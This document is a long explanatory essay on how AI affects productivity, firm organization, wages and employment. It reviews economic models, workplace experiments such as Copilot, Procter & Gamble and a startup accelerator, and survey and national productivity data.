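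| Code written ($a$) | Customer research ($b$) | Output ($Y$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.98 |
| unlimited | 2 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 4 | 3.92 |

The first tenfold increase in code raises output by 82 percent, the next by only 9 percent, and no amount of code can more than double output. But customer research becomes much more valuable. Doubling it would have raised output by a third at the start, but nearly doubles output once code is almost free. The company then has a strong reason to move its programmers to customer research, so a bottleneck can both limit the gains from amplification and encourage reorganization.

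The same reasoning can explain why automation sometimes raises pay. Jones notes in his slides that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 against training more radiologists. There are now more of them, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can make the remaining 25 percent more valuable. If AI does every task in a job, as it might for drivers, wages fall.

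For the whole economy, the result depends heavily on $\sigma$. When a task that accounts for a share $s$ of costs becomes free, output is multiplied by

$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). With an elasticity of $\sigma = 0.5$, making software free would raise output by about 2 percent. If AI replaced all cognitive labor, which makes up about half of all inputs, the same elasticity would imply that output doubles. But Jones's illustrative figure for that case, which Conversable Economist also reports, is a gain of only 19 percent, which fits an elasticity of about 0.2. Economists who agree on what AI will be able to do could therefore still disagree about whether it will raise output by a fifth or double it.

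Jones and Tonetti also estimated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had still improved as fast as they actually did, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. This suggests that most of the gain came from automating more tasks rather than from improving the machines that did already automated ones. To make the estimate, they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

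Growth accelerated in both scenarios they simulated. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If automation makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. They describe these numbers as preliminary.

Critics mostly accept the logic and dispute how long the bottlenecks will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the assumption of weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, based on an expectation that automation will come sooner. The objection is reasonable, because slow tasks hold back growth in the model only while people,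 who improve slowly, perform them.

The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, and inventors can only find new procedures for those tasks. It therefore can't represent a firm that reorganizes by dropping a slow task altogether, as the heart program did when it replaced most patients' first outpatient visit. A redesigned process may still have its own bottlenecks, such as a nurse who has to decide which alerts matter.

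### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, ask when AI systems could form firms of their own. Their model, developed at Google DeepMind, distinguishes competence at tasks such as coding or writing from coordination, the ability to work with others without losing information or pursuing conflicting goals.

In their main example, output per worker in a firm with $m$ workers, who can be people or copies of an AI system, is

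$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\phi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y_*-1}$

Here $L$ is the firm's competence and $y_*$ is its members' average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off; $\phi$ sets its size. The last factor is the loss from having to deal with more colleagues, which keeps growing as long as $y_*$ is below 1. Output per worker is highest where one more worker adds as much through the first effect as it takes away through the second:

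$\frac{\phi}{(1+m)^2} = \frac{1-y_*}{1+m}$

Solving for $m$ gives the firm's best size,

$m^* = \frac{\phi}{1-y_*} - 1$

Competence does not appear in this formula. If every worker becomes twice as skilled, the firm produces twice as much but its best size stays the same. With $\phi = 7/4$ and $y_* = 3/4$, the best size is 1.75 ÷ 0.25 − 1, or 6. Six coders in such a firm produce 5.0 units each, compared with 3.6 if they work alone. Twelve coders produce more as two firms of six than as one firm of twelve.

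As coordination approaches 1, the best size grows without limit:

| Coordination ($y_*$) | Best firm size ($m^*$) |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | no upper limit |

When this number is above 1, every added worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues call such AI "supercooperative". In a very large market, one giant AI firm could then produce more cheaply than any group of smaller ones. Human firms never reach this point because people have limited attention, lose context when they pass work on, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one AI model could in principle share all their information and work toward the same goal.

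Current systems fall well short of this. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that ten times as many AI agents produce only about three to five times as much output, although this leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They also expect regulation, limited computing capacity and competition among AI providers to prevent a single giant firm from emerging in practice.

#### Teams of people against copies of AI

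The model also shows how AI can outperform most individuals and still be less productive than a team. Each coder in the example scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer the reverse. A firm is held back by its weaker skill, so a specialist working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. AI with a competence of about 1.7 would match the average individual on a test but be much less productive than the team.

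Adding coordinators sharpens the contrast. A coordinator scores 1 at both tasks, the lowest competence of anyone, but has a coordination score of 0.97. Adding one raises the best firm size from six to seven, and the coordinator earns 2.41, compared with 0.70 for working alone. Tests of individual skills would not measure this contribution.

When average-level AI arrives, all 14 people in the example keep their jobs, but their pay falls because AI firms can add copies freely and drive down the price of output. Specialists' wages drop from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. If AI then becomes better than everyone at both tasks but no better at coordination, AI firms still have only about seven copies. Coordinators earn more than specialists in this case, 0.48 compared with 0.39, because they can make very skilled AI copies work together. If AI's coordination improves past 1 instead,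 the job losses fall on some of the coordinators.

#### Gradual and sudden job losses

Employment can fall in two ways in this model, depending on whether people and AI work in the same firms. In one example, Imas and colleagues raise AI's task skills from 3 toward 3.4 in a firm that employs both. The firm gradually replaces its specialists, whose average number falls from 4.58 to zero when AI's skill reaches about 3.30.

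In another example, people and AI work in separate firms. A copy of the AI costs 1, and people will not work for less than 1. A balanced human team of six produces 13.8 units per worker by the formula above. AI copies with a skill of 4 produce 12.2 units each when their coordination is 0.80, 13.7 at 0.85 and 14.1 at 0.86. Human firms can compete until AI's coordination passes about 0.85. Then AI firms become cheaper, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once, although AI's coordination has improved only slightly and its skill at each task has not changed. In a version with one kind of worker, wages fall toward their minimum before the job losses, so falling pay could be an early sign of losses that do not yet show in employment figures.

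#### How reorganization can reverse the effect on wages

Imas and colleagues divide the effect of better AI on a worker's wage into two parts. The technology effect is the change in what the worker is worth if the firm stays as it is. The reorganization effect comes from changes in the firm's size, its share of AI and its mix of human skills. In one of their examples, the technology effect alone steadily lowers a human coordinator's wage. But better AI also leads firms to grow, and good coordination is worth more in a larger firm. Raising average coordination by 0.01 increases output by about 2 percent in a firm of 6 and 3.6 percent in a firm of 34. The coordinator's wage therefore rises at first and falls only as AI improves further.

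Reorganization can also hurt workers. When AI firms drive human firms out of business, wages fall to the minimum people will accept, even if the human firms produced only a small share of total output. A forecast that assumes firms won't change could therefore get both the direction and the size of a wage change wrong.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not forecasts. They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanisms and concede that the formula for output is a little "ad hoc". No one could look up the equivalent of the 0.85 threshold for a real industry.

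### Augmentation, automation and reconstruction

Managers often describe the same changes as stages, and *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. In augmentation, AI helps with single tasks while people keep control of the order in which tasks are done. In automation, AI does routine tasks with little supervision, but the forms, queues, approvals and meetings remain. In reconstruction, people redesign the process around what AI can do, removing some steps and reordering others.

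In shopping, for example, AI might first summarize product reviews, then reorder groceries on request, and finally negotiate with sellers' AI agents on the customer's behalf. That last stage would require sellers to publish prices and terms that software can read, and someone would have to be responsible when an agent makes a bad purchase. Rothschild and colleagues argue that a lack of trust, data standards and incentives now holds back reconstruction more than limits on AI's abilities do.

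The first stage matches amplification as defined here, and the third matches reorganization. Automation, the second stage, lies in between because people's duties change while the process stays the same. The stages are a classification, not a tested model. No equation predicts when a firm moves from one stage to the next, and a firm can be in several at once. Rothschild and colleagues expect a new competitor to force reconstruction eventually, but they set no date, so slow progress can't count against their view. Two of them, Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier, also worked on the theory of chained tasks, so the two papers' agreement is not independent support.

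### Why job losses may appear first

In most of these models, firms adjust immediately. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) consider what happens when firms need time to adjust. An existing firm already has customers and a product, so it can cut the hours of work needed for each unit as soon as AI works well enough. A new firm has to develop a product and find buyers before it hires many people. Official statistics also record jobs at existing firms sooner than new kinds of work.

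Suppose a firm makes 100 units in 100 hours, and AI reduces the time per unit by 5 percent. If sales stay the same, the firm needs only 95 hours. Hours return to 100 only if sales grow by 5.3 percent or new products elsewhere create five hours of work. How far hours fall in the meantime depends on how quickly this happens.

Esposito and Zhang simulated an AI improvement that raises the efficiency of computing by 50 percent and makes it easier to start new projects. The results depended mainly on timing:

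| Assumption | Largest fall in paid hours | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves at once, and firms expand at once | 0.07% | after about 4 years |
| AI improves at once, and firms expand slowly | 4.58% | after about 3 years |
| AI improves over seven years, and firms expand slowly | 0.23% | after about 7 years |

The recovery isn't guaranteed. After 15 years, paid hours are 0.32 percent higher in the main case, but they are still 0.52 percent lower if people respond to higher incomes by choosing more leisure, even though people consume more. Lower employment would then partly reflect people's own choices.

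They support the argument with the history of computing. By 1998, American firms that had started hiring in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of workers on payrolls, while employment at older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. This shows how much new employers matter, but new firms replace old ones in any 20-year period, with or without computers. A better test compares industries. Older firms in industries more exposed to automation had already fallen behind by 1982. New firms in those industries seemed to make up some of the loss by 1998, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero.

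The evidence on AI is also inconclusive so far. Esposito and Zhang found no clear difference in job creation or job losses through early 2026 between industries more and less exposed to language models. That fits their third scenario, in which paid hours fall too little to detect, but they acknowledge that it also fits AI having had no effect on payrolls. The finding does count against a large, sudden fall in paid hours.

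### Why the models give different answers

| Model | Assumption that drives the result | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb | Other decisions depend on the one AI improves | A cheap way to isolate that decision |
| Demirer and colleagues | One check at the end is enough for a whole chain | Hidden errors, or checks that take much longer for longer chains |
| Jones and Tonetti | Slow tasks stay essential, and people do them | Machines that can do the last slow tasks |
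| Imas and colleagues | AI can run firms without people, and coordination limits their size | AI teams that never coordinate well |
| Esposito and Zhang | Firms expand slowly, and AI's work still needs human review | Faster sales growth, or AI that needs no review |

The most important disagreement is about whether production will always need people. In Esposito and Zhang's model, someone has to review AI's work, so every new product creates some paid work for people. In Jones's account of radiologists, the tasks that remain become more valuable because people still do them. Imas and colleagues allow a firm to consist entirely of AI copies, so better AI can lower wages in their model even if everybody keeps a job. The first two accounts are better guides to the labor market if AI-only firms are rare. Past automation is a poor guide if such firms become common, because electric motors and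 computers never competed with their owners as separate firms.

The models also treat time differently. In Imas and colleagues' model, a small improvement in AI's abilities can cause a large change, but the model doesn't specify how many months that change would take. They assume that a better arrangement can replace a whole industry as soon as it becomes worthwhile. But a firm with long contracts, loyal customers and working software has reasons to wait, as the owners of old steam-powered factories did, so employment could change slowly even if the threshold is sharp. AI firms would have fewer buildings to replace than factory owners did, but they would still need customers.

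Researchers could check several of these assumptions directly. They could time how long workers take to find errors in longer chains of AI work, and count how many the workers miss. Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output grows as identical AI copies are added, each with the same computing power. Most AI tests measure one system working alone, so a system's score could stay the same even if it got enough better at working in a large team to change which firms survive.

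## What experiments with AI at work have found

Randomized experiments, like the Kenyan lottery for power connections, can test some of the models' assumptions, but they can show only the changes that participants are free to make. An employee who receives a new tool can change her own habits but not her department's schedule, while the founder of a small startup can change almost everything.

### AI for individual workers

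Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Half received Copilot, an AI assistant built into their email, word-processing and video-meeting software. It could summarize a long email chain, draft a reply or list what people had discussed in a meeting. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used records from the software to see how people spent their time.

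Workers with access to the assistant spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of 11.7. Many of them rarely used it, so the researchers also scaled up the estimate, as in the Indian electrification study, to find the effect on people who used it in at least half the weeks. The published figures imply that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points:

effect on regular users = 1.29 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

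That saving is 31 percent of the time regular users had spent on email. The true figure is probably somewhat smaller, because the calculation attributes all the time saved to regular users, and occasional users may have saved some too. Regular users still replied to about as many conversations as before and gained almost four hours a week in blocks free of email.

Workers did not spend less time in meetings, although they used the assistant there more than anywhere else. Those with access spent about five more minutes a week in video meetings, on top of the usual 5.2 hours, but this difference could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from about half a minute less to ten minutes more, so the experiment was large enough to detect a meaningful average saving if there had been one. Workers also did not become the main author of more documents.

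Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the difference. Workers can change how they handle email on their own, but they need their colleagues to agree to a shorter meeting. Workers with the assistant were slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which they could decide alone. The assistant may also have made meetings more useful, so teams held more of them and used up the time they had saved. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on 56 firms, found that meeting time fell significantly in about as many firms as it rose. An average change of zero could therefore hide real changes in some firms.

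As with remote work, the effect of giving the assistant to a few people may not predict the effect of giving it to a whole office. The typical participant had only one close colleague with access. Workers with more such colleagues did not change their meetings more, but even in that group, only 37 percent of close colleagues had the assistant on average. Newer agents that can complete long tasks may also let one person change more without anyone else's agreement.

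Employers seem to have influenced how much people used the assistant. Average use ranged from 6 percent of weeks at one firm to 75 percent at another, and a worker's employer explained about twice as much of the variation in use as the worker's earlier habits did. Differences in training or management may account for this, but the researchers could not observe either.

### AI for teams

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports on an experiment at the consumer products company Procter & Gamble, where 791 professionals each spent a day in mid-2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on the language model GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

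| Condition | Proposals | Quality compared with one person without AI | Share rated in the top 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their average. If scores followed a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would mean that the average proposal by one person working with AI scored higher than about 64 percent of proposals by people working alone without it.

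One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, so a manager might consider giving one person work that used to take two. It is less clear that AI helped pairs. Pairs with AI scored higher than pairs without it, but a gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if AI made no difference. A company looking for a single outstanding idea may still want the second person, because only pairs with AI were clearly more likely than people working alone without AI to produce a top proposal.

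Among people working alone without AI, research staff mostly proposed technical ideas and commercial staff mostly proposed market-oriented ones. This difference disappeared among people who used AI. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, so this change may partly reflect what the model tends to write. Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long, which may have impressed the experts or helped them guess which ones involved AI.

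Choosing among ideas became a little harder with AI. Everyone wrote five ideas and then developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people using AI did so roughly 37 percent of the time. The ideas chosen by people using AI were still better, because all five tended to be better. This resembles Jones's weak links, since judgment matters more when ideas are plentiful.

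The researchers imposed these arrangements for a day, so the results can't show whether the company's managers would adopt them or whether better proposals would become better products. Over a longer period, AI might not reduce the need for colleagues. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a separate field experiment, found that employees' ties to one another increased, possibly because AI freed time for working together.

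### Teaching startups to reorganize

In 2025 the business school INSEAD ran an online accelerator, a short program that trains startup founders and introduces them to investors. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) used the program to test whether founders benefit more from AI when they learn how other firms have reorganized around AI. The program had 515 startups with a median team of four people, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*.

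Every startup received about $25,000 worth of credits and software from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, and three hours of technical training a week. The groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. According to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, 260 firms studied ordinary business topics, such as how to define a customer and test an idea. The other 255, chosen at random, studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI.

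One of these companies was FazeShift, which automates the collection of money that customers owe businesses. In the usual eight-step process, clerks copy figures between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift's software does all eight steps and leaves only the exceptions to people. Another was Ryz Labs, which uses AI to build three versions of a product at once. Firms normally choose one design and spend months on it. Ryz Labs tests the best version on a call with a user and rebuilds parts of it during the call.

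#### The mapping problem

The researchers call the founders' difficulty the mapping problem, or "discovering where and how AI creates value within a firm's production process". It is hard because a founder can try AI on almost anything, and one use can change the value of another. In a process with ten steps, a founder could use AI on any one step or on several at once, which makes 1,023 possible combinations.

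Most people start by using AI for single steps close to what they already do, such as drafting emails. But AI may save time only when it handles a chain of steps, as in Demirer and colleagues' model, so a founder who tests one step at a time could wrongly decide not to use AI at all.

#### What the startups achieved

Founders reported their revenue, customers, tasks and uses of AI every week. According to thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, two people independently checked whether each reported use was valid and new, and a third settled disagreements. These checks would catch a founder who listed the same use twice, but not one who exaggerated revenue.

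| Outcome | Startups that saw the reorganization cases, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (8.8 against 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Gained paying customers | 18% more likely (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labor | no change |

The extra tasks were almost all internal, such as building products and financial models. Founders did not do more customer interviews or investor pitches. These firms grew without planning to hire more people, which fits the finding in *AI-Native Firms* that startups built around AI are 25 percent smaller than comparable ones.

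The workshops also changed where founders used AI. Both groups used it about equally for writing, research and drafting sales messages, but the group that saw the cases used it more for product development, strategy and automating workflows. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services startup that replaced its chain of dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff with connected AI modules. That startup clearly reorganized its work, but a count of uses cannot show how many other firms did, because nine separate tools for working faster would also count as nine uses.

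### How much the startup results show

The 1.9 measures how much the reorganization cases added to revenue, compared with ordinary business lessons. Every startup had AI, so the figure does not isolate the effect of AI itself. Kim, Kim and Koning conclude that AI improves firm performance, but this assumes that the workshops raised revenue by changing how founders used AI. The shift toward product development supports that assumption, although the cases also contained business advice.

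This matters most for the fall in outside capital. One of the cases was Ranger, a software-testing company that sold its service before automating it and therefore put off raising money. A founder who had just studied Ranger might ask investors for less without having found any new use for AI. The figure is also based on what founders said they wanted, which may differ from what they will eventually need.

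The researchers also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26 percent, but this adds little independent evidence. The group that saw the cases found 2.7 more uses on average, and 1.26 to the power of 2.7 is about 1.9, so the estimate mostly spreads the same revenue gain over the extra uses. It does not show that any firm could raise its revenue by a quarter by finding one more use for AI.

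#### A few firms with large gains

The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the average may not reflect what an ordinary firm gained. In a hypothetical example with 100 startups in each group, 90 in the control group earn $1,000 each and 10 earn $11,000 each, which totals $200,000. In the other group, 90 also earn $1,000 each, but the top 10 earn $29,000 each. That group's total is $380,000, or 1.9 times as much, even though 90 of its 100 startups earn nothing extra.

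The top tenth of the group that saw the cases contains only about 25 firms, so a few large contracts could strongly affect the result. Random assignment makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that one group got far more of the promising startups. The researchers reduced this risk by balancing the groups on whether firms already had revenue, investment and a launched product.

thinkingaides noticed a chart in which 46.6 percent of the firms that saw the cases had any revenue, compared with 48.1 percent of the others. If that is right, the workshops did not help more firms start earning, and the gain came from firms that earned more. It is hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers, unless some founders counted customers who had signed up but had not yet paid.

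The 11-point rise in the share of firms with paying customers suggests that the benefits reached beyond a few top firms, since each firm counts once however large its contracts are. That makes it more informative about typical firms than the revenue figure, though an investor who owns shares in many startups might care mostly about the top few.

#### Ten weeks of results

The experiment lasted about ten weeks, so a firm could win a customer in that time but not learn whether the customer would stay. Kim, Kim and Koning's *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the plan they registered as the program began, lists the main outcomes as uses of AI, an index of progress, and whether the firm was still operating six months after the program. Revenue was a secondary outcome. The results paper is dated March 2026, less than six months after the program ended.

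Differences in which firms survive could bias the results in either direction. *Learning to Quit?* describes an experiment with 553 American startups in which intensive training made firms more likely to close, and to close sooner. The survivors earned more and raised more money than survivors in the control group. Closing a hopeless business can be good for its founder, but looking only at survivors would overestimate the training's benefit to the average firm.

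Early revenue is also a poor measure of hidden errors. The researchers counted tasks but did not measure how well the firms had done them. thinkingaides worries about one startup that used an AI agent as its clinical affairs specialist, drawing up plans for medical trials. A mistake in those plans might not surface within ten weeks. Customers' willingness to pay is some evidence of quality, but mostly it suggests that the work has no faults they can see.

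### Hospitals, governments and large firms

For startups with tools and training, the experiment is good evidence that not knowing what to reorganize was holding many of them back. They had few other obstacles, since a four-person company can change its whole process in a week, much as a manufacturer building a new plant could place electric machines wherever the work required. But established organizations have customers, contracts and software that depend on the current process. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that manufacturers' productivity fell at first when they adopted AI, and that young firms fared better than older ones.

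A hospital director who attended the same workshops might learn to replace routine appointments with monitoring at home. She would still have to persuade doctors to change their schedules and insurers to pay for the monitoring, and a mistake could injure a patient. In a government office, the law may require a particular official to make a decision or give citizens a right to appeal it. Even if the staff understand AI well, removing such a step may take a vote in parliament.

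Large firms fall in between. They have more processes to search, so a good map could be worth more to them than to a startup, and their executives can order changes that no single employee could make. But those executives may not know how the work is done, and the employees who know often can't change it. A startup's founder usually has both the knowledge and the authority.

A better experiment for established organizations would randomly assign clinics or offices to receive AI tools, help with redesigning their work, both or neither. If $Y$ is an outcome such as patients treated per week, the extra benefit of combining the two is

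$Y_{both} - Y_{tools} - Y_{redesign} + Y_{neither}$

Suppose clinics treat 100 patients with neither AI tools nor redesigned work, 104 with the tools alone, 103 with the redesign alone and 120 with both. The combination adds 13 patients beyond the separate gains of 4 and 3. The startup experiment could not measure this extra gain, because every firm had the tools. A trial to measure it would need many clinics and probably several years, since each clinic counts as only one case however many patients it treats.

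## What surveys and records of AI use show

Most organizations adopt AI outside experiments, so researchers rely on surveys and records to study its effects. They have measured use most, but a high rate of use is weak evidence that companies are producing more or have reorganized. A company can use AI without producing more, and it can produce more without changing how it is organized.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

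The Census Bureau estimated that 24.6 percent of American businesses were using AI in the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, up from 17.3 percent in early November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large businesses use it more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six Census surveys and found that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four.

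The Census figures are hard to compare over time because the bureau keeps changing the question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". Then it began asking about use in "any of its business functions". Among the largest businesses, the share answering yes rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent in February 2026, and the new wording probably caused much of that jump. The share reached about 40 percent by October, a rise the wording doesn't explain because it had already changed before February. On October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", so later figures may not be comparable either.

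Other measures are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That figure seems to cover customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, who may not be typical. In a survey of executives, 78 percent of American firms were using AI in November 2025, when the Census figure was about 18 percent.

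Part of this gap comes from differences in what the surveys measure. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, while the executives chose from a list of technologies that included robots and software for making images. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's explanations include differences in what respondents know about their own firms and a wish to appear up to date. TechInformed also describes the 78 percent as the share of the labor force working at firms that use AI. If so, it should be compared with the Census figure weighted by employment, which was 32 percent. The gap is then much smaller, though still large.

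The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs has risen from 33 to 45 percent, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. In the working paper behind that summary, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Two people with nearly the same job often differ in whether they use it at all, which would be surprising if their employers had rebuilt the job around it.

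| Who is counted | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, previous two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US businesses with at least 250 employees | average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US businesses paying for AI | September 2026 | more than half |
| US firms in the survey of executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| US workers, generative AI for their jobs | published September 2026 | 45% |

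### What executives report

The survey of executives is the best evidence on how much AI has changed firms' results. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run three of the four national surveys, which helps them recruit senior people. The American survey doesn't pay respondents, and staff check their identities, because paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors.

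Across the four countries, 69 percent of firms used AI. Yet more than 90 percent of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected productivity, defined as sales per employee. AI raised productivity by an average of 0.29 percent over the three years, and its average effect on employment was close to zero. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

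Executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, almost five times the gain of the past three, and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expect productivity to rise by about 2.3 percent. The share of firms using AI would rise only from 69 to 75 percent, so executives must expect most of the productivity gain to come from firms that already use AI and will get more out of it.

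The averages are less precise than they look, because executives chose among five ranges instead of giving a number. Yotzov and colleagues counted a gain of up to 5 percent as 2.5 percent and anything larger as 7.5 percent. For the next three years, 25 percent of executives expected a small gain, 12 percent a large one and 60 percent no effect. If the remaining 3 percent expected a small loss, the average is

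0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 − 0.03 × 2.5 ≈ 1.45 percent

which is close to the published figure. More than half of it comes from the 12 percent who expected large gains. If those firms in fact gained 20 percent each, the average would be about 3 percent. A survey built this way can detect many firms working slightly faster, but it would badly underestimate a few firms that reorganized and gained a great deal, as some startups did in the accelerator experiment.

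Executives' expectations are worth taking seriously because their forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead have been quite accurate. Businesses have also predicted their own use of AI well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms in the Census survey planned to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June roughly that share were (Federal Reserve 2026). But predicting whether your firm will buy a tool is much easier than predicting what the tool will do for it, and most of these executives had seen no effect yet. In less than a year, British executives raised their forecast for productivity from 1.5 to 1.9 percent and their forecast for job losses from 0.8 to 1.4 percent.

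A subgroup of the British executives who expected AI to reduce employment expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, so job losses might show up first among people looking for work. American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. The survey excludes firms that do not exist yet, which provide many of the new jobs in Esposito and Zhang's model.

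### Why individual gains may not reach the firm

Some people report far larger gains. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. The gain in value may be smaller because people use AI to do low-value work faster or to do things they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. The doctors who believed their scribe saved hours a week also overestimated its help.

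Even if workers report their own gains accurately, the firm may not gain. Peck (2026), in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, quotes Brian Elliott of the consulting firm Charter, who says that at almost every company, workers have reported gains but the organization has not seen results. He says AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it, which is the kind of bottleneck Jones describes. Peck also reports that banks are holding back from larger changes because they fear hacks and might be liable for what an AI agent does with a customer's account.

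Executives may also miss gains that take the form of better work, since these may not raise sales per employee. Some employees use AI even though their firm hasn't adopted it, and their managers may not know. Reports of no effect from nine in ten executives are therefore good evidence against large gains at most firms, but weaker evidence against small ones.

### Is AI visible in national productivity?

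American productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. Output per hour outside farming rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter alone it rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947.

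People disagree about whether AI has anything to do with this. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said in February 2026 that there were "still no signs of AI in the incoming data" on employment, productivity or inflation (quoted in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*, 2026). The same week, the podcast The AI Daily Brief's *AI is Now Visible in Productivity Statistics* (2026) took the opposite view. By November, Peck reports, Slok was pointing out that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

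Flat profit margins do not prove that AI has failed to raise productivity. If every firm in an industry saves the same amount, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, so margins and revenue per worker might not rise. Faster national productivity growth doesn't prove that AI has raised productivity either, because the figure is an average that starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and includes the pandemic. In manufacturing, productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the past year.

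American executives reported that AI raised productivity by less than 0.3 percent over three years, or under 0.1 percentage points a year. Productivity has grown 0.8 points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, so by this rough estimate AI would account for about a tenth of the acceleration. The estimate leaves out new firms, and it may be too low if executives have overlooked some gains.

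An effect of that size is too small to see in the official data. The bureau first estimated growth over the year at 2.1 percent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*) and revised it to 2.4 percent a month later. That revision was three times as large as the yearly effect that executives report. If American executives are right about the next three years, AI will add about 0.75 points to yearly productivity growth. That would be large enough to notice, but economists would still have to separate it from everything else that affects productivity and allow for the productivity J-curve, which can hide gains while firms are still investing.

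Comparisons between countries and industries avoid some of these problems. Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* found higher labor productivity where more European businesses had adopted AI, especially for recognizing images and automating processes. But in the survey of executives, firms that were already more productive were more likely to use AI, so higher productivity could be either a cause or a result of AI adoption.

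### Have firms changed how they work?

Few surveys ask about changes in organization. The most detailed is a supplement to the Census survey, which about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing, business strategy, and information technology. Firms were least likely to use it in production, distribution and purchasing, where a change would affect the largest number of other steps.

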